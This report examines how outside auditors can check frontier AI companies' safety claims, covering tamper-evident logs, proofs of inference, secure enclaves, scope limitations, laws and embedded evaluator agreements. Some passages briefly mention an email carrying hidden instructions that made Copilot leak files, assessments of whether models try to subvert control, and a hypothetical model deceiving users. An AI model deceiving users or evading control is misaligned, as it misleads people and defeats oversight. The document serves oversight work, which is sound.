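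The company should finalize the full list of records before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should then collect the chosen records immediately, because a week's notice would give someone time to alter 150 files.

### How do tamper-evident logs work?

A tamper-evident log protects records that already exist. It relies on hashes, short codes that software computes from data. Changing one character of the data produces a different hash.

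1. For each new record, the software computes a hash from the record and the previous hash, so that the hashes form a chain.
2. Every night, the company sends the latest hash to the auditor. The hash doesn't let the auditor read the records.
3. At the audit, the auditor recomputes the chain from the records and compares the result with the stored hashes.

An auditor can detect deleted log records if the company computes each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash, then sends the auditor a copy of the new hashes every night. If someone later removes record 412 and recomputes the chain, every hash after that point will differ from the auditor's copy. If the company kept the only copy, it could delete the record and rebuild the chain, and the auditor would have no earlier hashes to compare.

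The log forces anyone who wants to deceive the auditor to do so early, often before they know which records will matter. It can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. It takes less work than the other technical checks because hashes are easy to compute, though engineers still have to connect every relevant system to the log.

### When only an insider would know

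Some of the most serious actions leave few records. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of disabling a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They propose protected reporting channels and whistleblower rewards, because an insider may know exactly what is missing.

A reward for reporting could make a large difference when many people know about a deletion. Suppose eight employees know that a colleague deleted records and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to 83%. Anyone planning a deletion would also have more reason to worry that an accomplice would report it. But if only one person knows, the same reward raises the chance of a report only to 20%, and that person may be the one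 who deleted the records.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A voluntary AI audit produces no penalty to share, so someone else has to fund the reward. The reward might also have to be large to tempt employees who own valuable shares in the company. The funder should pay only when other evidence confirms the claim, to discourage false reports. Reports should go directly to the auditor, because an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to use a channel that the company's managers can read.

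### Is the tested model the one customers use?

A company could give the auditor one model and customers a cheaper or less restricted one. The simplest check, a form of fingerprinting, is to send the same prompts to both many times and compare how often each answer appears. This needs only ordinary access, but it can miss a switch that affects only a small share of requests. Brundage and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know the limits of fingerprinting and have barely studied whether it can detect new system prompts or filters.

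An auditor with deeper access can compare the model's internal activations. *TOPLOC* describes a way to make a compact fingerprint of these activations. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Checking a fingerprint requires the model's weights and the full input text. Customers of a closed model lack both, but an auditor with white-box access could have them.

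An auditor can also rerun a sample of logged requests and compare the outputs with those in the log. The outputs can differ even if nobody has altered the log, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference to accept, and accepting more makes cheating easier.

Hardware attestation lets the auditor rely on the chip instead of the company's staff:

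1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When a server starts, the hardware computes hashes of its software and, in some designs, of the model it loads.
3. The chip signs these hashes with its key.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.

Anthropic has described a related design in which only servers that pass such a check can read users' encrypted data. Attestation is fast enough for some live services, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically impractical for running the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several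 terabytes of memory.

### What can FlashProve prove?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that applies this idea to a model's replies. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply, the company then computes a proof that those weights produced the reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights.

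Researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
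| Prove a reply | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Store the proof of a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| Extra GPU time compared with normal use | About 72 times on average, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

The only earlier proof of this model's output took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, though the hardware may have differed.

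Proving every reply would still take far too much computing for most services, but an auditor can ask for proofs of a sample. Suppose a company secretly sends 1% of requests to another model. If the auditor picks 300 replies at random after the company has sent them, there is a 95% chance that at least one came from the other model. The company can't produce a valid proof for that reply. At the tested speed, one chip would take about 47 minutes to prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens. A larger model would take longer, but the amount of computing looks manageable.

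The more serious problem is that an honest company might also fail to produce a proof. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, but live services normally use floating-point numbers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the two versions can produce different outputs on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely. Unless the company serves the whole-number version, an auditor can't treat a missing proof as evidence that the company switched models.

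FlashProve-Next is meant to solve this by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. But its default settings tolerate faults in just under half of the computation, or substitutions of just under half of the tokens. Song expects most realistic ways of saving money to exceed those limits. Lowering the limits to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also much less proven at scale. One demonstration, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

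Other 2026 designs make different trade-offs. *Sable* (2026) proves exact outputs for auditors of open models, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the full proof with statistical sampling to reduce computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a check about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in its comparison, but with weaker guarantees.

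Software bugs could undermine any of these systems. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. Someone still has to check by hand that they do. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

Even a perfect proof would show only which weights produced a reply. The auditor would still have to confirm that the commitment matches the model they tested, and would need other evidence about the filters and monitoring around that model. The proof also wouldn't reveal a second model that the company uses internally without disclosing it.

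### Can a company prove how it trained a model?

Proof of training is meant to show that a declared process produced the final weights. In one approach, the company saves its code, the order of its training data and regular checkpoints. The auditor reruns the training from some randomly chosen checkpoints and checks that each rerun ends close to the next saved checkpoint.

If the training run is divided into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 30 chosen at random takes about 3% of the original computation. If the company fabricated 10% of the stretches, the auditor has a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If it fabricated only one, the chance is 3%, and one stretch might be enough to train a hidden behaviour into the model. As with rerunning replies, rounding differences make it hard to decide how closely the repeated results must match the originals.

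Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let auditors check training without seeing the data and code. The workshop summary describes research on proving how much computation a training run used, but lists assurance of training as a direction for future work. For now, auditors shouldn't expect a cryptographic proof of a frontier model's whole training. Even with one, they would still need compute accounting to check that the company had no other training runs.

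### What should the auditor conclude when access is refused?

Financial auditors call a restriction on their work a scope limitation. The international standard ISA 705 (*Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*) covers restrictions that management imposes after the audit has begun. If such a restriction is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor asks management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee management, such as the board, and looks for other evidence.

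If the other evidence isn't enough, the conclusion depends on how much the gap matters. Under ISA 705, auditors give a qualified opinion, in which they endorse the accounts except for a specified matter, when the possible effects are material but not "pervasive". When the effects could be both, auditors either withdraw or issue a disclaimer, stating that they can't give an opinion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) defines effects as pervasive if they spread beyond specific items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding. PCAOB's *AS 3105* is stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. If these significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

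These standards cover financial statements, but an AI auditor could apply the same logic:

| What happens | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The company withholds one set of minutes, but dated approvals and messages establish the same facts | No change to the opinion |
| The company withholds the logs of one internal agent from an audit of all its agents | A qualified opinion that excludes that agent |
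| The company claims to have no undisclosed training runs but withholds its compute records | A disclaimer on that claim |
| The company claims to have had no breaches, and the auditor recovers 20 deleted records of breaches | An adverse opinion, which states that the claim is false |

Under AS 3105, an auditor can't write "except for the above-mentioned limitation", because the reader needs to know what the missing evidence could have shown. An AI auditor might write that staff followed the escalation procedure "except for any breaches that the missing agent's logs might have revealed".

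A company's deletion policy doesn't excuse missing evidence. If evidence once existed but is unavailable because of management's retention policy, the PCAOB treats that as a possible reason to qualify or disclaim an opinion. For example, if a company deletes staff messages after 30 days, the auditor may have no reason to suspect deception but still can't confirm what they would have shown.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105, but those standards don't tell an auditor to assume that the withheld evidence is damaging. An auditor who lacks the evidence to form an opinion can issue a disclaimer, but needs evidence that the accounts are wrong to issue an adverse opinion.

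A company's refusal to give access is stronger evidence of a problem if an honest company would be unlikely to refuse. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious problem in the area the auditor wants to examine. If 60% of those companies would refuse access and 30% of the others would too, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a problem only to 18%. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the records on the company's premises and take no copies. If 50% of companies with a problem would still refuse, but only 5% of the others would, a refusal raises the probability to 53%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an auditor should offer a safer form of access before drawing any inference. Even then, the auditor should report the refusal and its consequences, but not accuse the company of wrongdoing without direct evidence.

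### Can this work without a regulator?

A disclaimer is a serious problem for a US public company because the company has to file audited accounts, and the SEC generally won't accept accounts with a disclaimer. An AI company that volunteers for an audit faces no such consequence. It may be able to end the audit, hire a less demanding auditor or keep the report private.

A company can avoid a scope limitation by agreeing to a narrow audit at the start. Under AS 3105, an auditor can report on the balance sheet alone, and this isn't a scope limitation if the auditor has full access to the information behind it. An AI auditor could likewise issue a clean opinion on one chatbot without examining the company's internal agents. The opinion would be correct, but readers might not notice how little it covers. The auditor should list the main areas outside the audit and say who chose to exclude them.

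Adverse inference can have some effect without a regulator if the auditor publishes the refusal and someone acts on it. For example, an insurer could charge more, or a large customer could delay a contract. This pressure is probably weakest on companies with serious problems, since they may prefer a vague suspicion to a documented finding.

Even an established audit profession needs enforcement. In 2024 the SEC permanently suspended the accounting firm BF Borgers over deliberate and systemic failures in audits and reviews that companies used in more than 1,500 filings. Those failures happened despite detailed standards and a dedicated regulator. AI auditing has neither yet, so an auditor that accepts a company's unjustified refusal to provide evidence and issues a clean opinion risks little more than its reputation. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could change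 that. They also want an independent process to settle whether a refusal was justified, because the company and the auditor both have an interest in the answer.

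## How can companies share sensitive information safely?

A company that refuses to show an auditor something may have a good reason. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, attribute the leak to human and technical errors and weak protections. Other kinds of evidence would do different harm if they got out:

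| Evidence | What could happen if it leaks |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model without its filters, or train its safeguards away |
| Training methods and data | A competitor or foreign government can build a similar model |
| Users' conversations and complaints | Strangers learn about users' health, work or finances, and the company may have broken privacy law |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Attackers learn which harmful tasks the model can do and which safeguards fail |
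| Minutes, incident reports and staff messages | Lawyers can use them to argue that the company knew about a danger |

Sharing can cause legal problems even if nothing leaks. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so an auditor might have to exclude some of its staff. Auditors also risk being sued, for example by a company whose share price fell after an honest finding. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so they may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as either the developer or the auditor remains liable for harm.

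### Does every reviewer add a point of attack?

The security argument against audits is that each reviewer adds an account, a device and a person whom an attacker could trick or bribe. If each reviewer's account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that an attacker gets into at least one of 20 accounts that year. Attackers have used trusted outsiders in this way. In August 2025, Google reported that hackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take customer data.

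How much reviewers add to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already have access. If 2,000 employees can read a set of records, adding 20 reviewers increases the number of people with access by 1%. If only ten people can access the model weights, adding 20 reviewers triples that number. The argument that reviewers increase the risk of a leak is therefore strong for weights and weak for an incident report that half the company can already read.

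Reviewers can also find weaknesses that attackers would otherwise use. Outside researchers at Aim Security discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute's experts help developers find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. If an auditor finds 200 unused accounts that can read the weights, and the company closes them, the audit has removed far more points of attack than it added. Only audits that examine security provide this benefit.

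### What did RUSI's taskforce find?

The paper by Hurel and colleagues is the report of the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up the taskforce to study these risks. The taskforce consulted 39 people, including evaluators, security specialists, policy researchers and staff of frontier developers, through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

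The report identifies seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company trained it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after it should have ended. It uses a matrix to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

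Every kind of access carries some risk. Even ordinary queries do, because a competitor can use the answers to train a copy of the model. Permission to change a model's weights carries the most risk. Stolen credentials and access that never expires worsen nearly every other risk, so the report treats account management as a core protection for every audit.

The ratings are a useful checklist but weak evidence of how often anything goes wrong. They rest partly on expert judgment. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. The matrix also doesn't isolate the risk that an auditor adds. For example, it rates query access "high" for jailbreaks, but anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot. And permission to change weights is much less dangerous if the auditor works on a separate copy that never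 reaches customers.

The taskforce recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on common names for levels of access and state which level each kind of test needs. It wants shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and security checks on evaluators before they get any. It also wants companies to share information about incidents, so that real data can replace some of the guesses in the matrix. The first of RUSI's key recommendations is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. However, the report doesn't define "sufficient access", so a company could accept every recommendation and still give an auditor very little access.

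### Which arrangement suits which evidence?

Brundage and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues describe most of the arrangements below, many of which come from finance, mergers and government work.

| Arrangement | How it works | Evidence it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Company-issued device | The auditor reads files on a laptop that the company monitors and can lock | Policies, process documents, minutes |
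| On-site work | The auditor reads files at the company's offices and takes no copies | Staff messages, incident files, details of new vulnerabilities |
| Clean room | The auditor works on an isolated system that blocks copying, screenshots and outside connections | Weights, training data, raw logs |
| Clean team | Named reviewers see the secrets and stay out of any work in which they could use them | Training methods, if the auditor also works for competitors |
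| Tiered access | Each reviewer gets only the files that their task requires | Audits that draw on many kinds of evidence |
| Time and rate limits | Access ends on a set date, and the system caps the number of queries | Raw reasoning, unreleased models |
| Split work | Each reviewer sees one part of the evidence | Hazardous test results, security designs |
| Confidentiality agreement | The auditor promises secrecy and faces penalties for a breach | Everything non-public, including interviews |
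| AI-written summary | A model reads the originals and leaves out sensitive details | Large collections of messages or conversations |

A company-issued laptop protects the company's files, but it also lets the company read the auditor's notes. The auditor should record anything said in confidence, such as an engineer's criticism of a manager, on a device the company can't read.

On-site work and clean rooms are good at stopping reviewers from taking large files, such as a model's weights, but they can't stop a reviewer from remembering a training trick that fits in one sentence. A clean team addresses this by restricting what the reviewer does next. For example, a reviewer who has studied one developer's training methods might have to stay off the audit of its competitor for a year.

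Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of access. General auditors would read governance documents through the company's ordinary systems, and technical evaluators would examine weights and security incidents in a clean room. Their proposal is for internal auditors, so a company would probably want tighter controls for external auditors.

Rate limits make it harder to copy a model, but they also limit how much an auditor can test. OpenAI gave Apollo Research time-limited and rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Suppose an auditor gets 500 queries a day for ten days. If the 5,000 answers contain no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. With a cap of 50 queries a day, the bound would be 0.6%. Auditors should therefore work out how many queries they need to support their conclusion before agreeing to a cap.

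Splitting the work among several reviewers limits what any one leak can reveal, but the reviewers may miss a danger that becomes clear only when someone combines their findings. One reviewer might learn that a model can write malware, and another that an internal agent has unrestricted internet access. A lead auditor has to see both findings, but not necessarily all the evidence behind them.

Confidentiality agreements deter deliberate leaks but do little against hackers. Penalties also have to be realistic, because a small non-profit can't pay for the loss of a model worth billions of dollars, and a contract that makes it liable for that loss may only discourage it from doing the audit. Requiring auditors to report breaches quickly and delete files after the audit is probably more useful.

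AI-written summaries are the least mature option. The model might miss the one message that matters, and if it is the company's own model, the auditor may be relying on a system under audit. The auditor can check a random sample of summaries against the originals on site. If 5% of the summaries leave out something important, checking 50 gives a 92% chance of finding at least one of them, but it would probably miss a single omission among thousands.

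An auditor can often answer questions about user data without reading individual records. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, makes a tool called PySyft that lets an outsider write a program using made-up data. The owner of the real data approves the program, runs it on that data and returns only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside researchers used this approach to study private viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion. EleutherAI describes an outside evaluator using PySyft to look for harmful material in a model's private training data. An AI auditor could count complaints that mention self-harm in the same way. Totals can still expose someone if the group is small, so the company should withhold a count of one or two, or report it only approximately.

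### How does a secure enclave work?

The arrangements described so far mostly protect the company from the auditor, but a secure enclave can protect each from the other. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts the contents of its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The enclave provides a signed attestation of what software it is running, which both sides can check before they send anything in.

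Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). It used an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud and worked like this:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and the institute put test questions on another. Each also supplied a fake version with the same format.
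2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using the fake versions.
3. Both organisations read the program, checked the enclave's signature and gave their approval.
4. The real model and questions travelled through encrypted channels into the enclave, which ran the test.
5. The enclave sent the results to the researcher, deleted what remained and shut down.

The design hid the model's weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. Both parties could read the evaluation program, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

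Neither side in the pilot had a secret to protect, because the model was GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own, and the test was five rows from a public biology dataset. The pilot therefore tested the procedure but didn't show that companies would trust it with anything valuable. Writing, approving and running the program took 28 minutes, only 71 seconds of which was computing time. Trask and colleagues also warn that the timing of messages between the many chips a large model needs could leak information.

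### Has anyone used an enclave for real secrets?

Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind evaluation in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a proprietary Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. AVERI used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined adds, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the model's responses were also hidden from Google.

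*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the newer system also lets each side black out sensitive lines of code before the other reads the program. Software then checks that the hidden lines use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. The side that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

This trial improves on the 2024 pilot but has two important limits. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that ran on a machine with one H100, so the trial didn't show whether the method works for the largest models. Trask and colleagues also say that users have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner in this trial, so a sceptical evaluator would prefer to use another company's data centre.

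Enclaves suit tests that the auditor can write in advance. They are awkward for exploratory work, because an auditor who wants to follow up a strange answer may need approval for a new program. They also can't replace interviews or a review of board minutes.

### What if the company trains on the auditor's tests?

When an auditor queries a model through an ordinary API, the company receives every question and could train the model to answer those questions well. Suppose a model fails 10% of 500 safety questions. If the company trains it on 300 of them until it passes all 300, its failure rate on the full test drops to 4%, but it still fails 10% of users' new questions.

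This can happen by accident if someone adds old logs to a training set. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. They also point out that contracts and promises not to log prompts still rely on trust.

Some protections against theft make this problem worse, because they create logs from which the company can read the auditor's test. The taskforce's list of controls includes session logs and reviews of query patterns to catch evaluators who are copying a model. Gomez and colleagues would log everything an evaluator does in a clean room. One compromise would be to record the time and amount of data openly but encrypt the prompts, and to decrypt them only if the auditor and the company agree there is reason to suspect a breach.

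Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest adding canary data to the test, such as a long random string that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the test. A canary can't prevent a leak, and it won't reveal training on reworded questions, so the auditor should also hold back some questions. In the example above, the model would pass all 300 leaked questions but fail about 20 of the 200 it had never seen, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

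An enclave prevents the company from seeing the questions, but the company can still learn from the scores. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best result. A company could do the same with a hidden test if it could run the test often enough. The auditor should limit the number of runs and have the company say beforehand which checkpoint will be tested.

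Keeping the test questions secret also makes it harder for the company to fix what the auditor finds, or to show that a question was unfair. The auditor can give the company a few of the failed questions after the test and replace them before the next one.

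## What information can an auditor demand by law or by agreement?

Secure laptops and enclaves help only once a company has agreed, or is required, to share something. As of December 2026, several laws let public authorities demand information from frontier developers, but the main ones don't give that power to private auditors. An outside reviewer's access depends on its agreement with the company, and the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 differ widely.

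### Who can demand what by law?

| Law or code | Who receives information | What they receive | What a private auditor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, mainly through its AI Office | Documents, answers to questions, and access to the model | Access only as an expert appointed by the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, and outside evaluators | Safety frameworks and model reports for the office; model access for the evaluators | The benefit of a promise that the auditor can't enforce |
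| California's SB 53 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Published frameworks and model reports; incident reports and risk summaries for the office | No right of access |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and a new state office | Much the same as in California | No right of access |

The EU has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the technical documents the Act requires, and for any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model through an API, source code or other technical means. The office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale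 dangers from the most capable models. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A private evaluator appointed this way could get access backed by law, but would work on the Commission's questions and under its confidentiality rules.

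Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who follow certain rules, and their disclosure policies normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator that a signatory turns away can tell the AI Office but has no right to access.

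California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks, though the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

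SB 53's rule on redactions may still help an auditor. A developer may redact (black out) parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an auditor negotiating access can ask for a specific document that the company is required to have.

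New York's RAISE Act, as amended by agreement with the governor, closely follows California's law. The main difference here is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

Lawmakers could give private auditors a legal right to information for safety audits of frontier models, as they have for other kinds of audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give their auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and to answer their questions. The UK's Companies Act 2006 lets a company's financial auditor inspect its books at any time and require its staff to explain them.

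Congress may give the US government new powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### What did the companies promise in September 2026?

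In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum also cites posts by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as calls for embedded evaluators.

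Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could "partner" with an auditor by letting it query one model for a week.

"Employee-like" is also vague, because a new recruiter and the head of security are both employees. In its September letter, the Forum defines it more usefully by asking for the access given to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments inside the company, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

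Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that some banking regulators station inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. This objection to the comparison seems right, because examiners of US national banks can question a bank's officers under oath, and the bank can't remove the examiners. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Disclosing these ties helps readers allow for them, but an accounting firm would probably have to keep such staff off the audit.

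### What did each company agree to?

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The three arrangements below have the most detailed published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
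| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
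| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Restrictions on what employees say in conversation | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and desks. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Material that can be redacted includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't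 reveal what was redacted. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the limits of the agreement. A team from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, will work at OpenAI's offices, read models' raw reasoning and run some of its own tests. Transluce can request anything else it needs, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early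 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Suppose it finds that a released model deceives users in 1% of tests and an internal model does so in 12%. The public would learn only the first figure, even though anyone can test the released model and almost nobody outside OpenAI can test the internal one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full findings, so OpenAI's managers can't keep the second figure from everyone who oversees them.

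OpenAI's other two agreements, described earlier, are with METR on a single training run and with Goodfire on models' internal workings. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but that agreement was still preliminary in November. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

An audit with a narrow subject can still take a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on automated research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If all six of Apollo Research's staff work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks on four claims. OpenAI's assessors may therefore learn more about a few questions but miss problems that a team with wider access would find by chance.

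### Who pays?

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic either, but received free tokens (credit for using Anthropic's models), which it spent mostly on data analysis.

Free tokens create a smaller conflict of interest than a fee does. METR says it uses the access and tokens it receives from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that relies on free access and tokens for its everyday work would lose more than one assessment if its relationship with the company ended. Publishing the tokens' market value each year, next to the evaluator's total budget, would let readers judge how much this reliance matters.

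Goodfire's position is harder to assess from outside. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but auditing a company that might buy it for that much would still differ from auditing an ordinary client.

### Which redaction terms applied to which METR report?

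METR published several reports on AI companies in 2026, and the companies' rights over the text differed between reports. The terms in Anthropic's October announcement did not govern all of this work.

| METR's work | The company's rights over publication |
|---|---|
| Report on several developers, covering February and March | Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose |
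| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident, August | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Two reports on automated research at Anthropic, 5 November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October | Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, with no veto |

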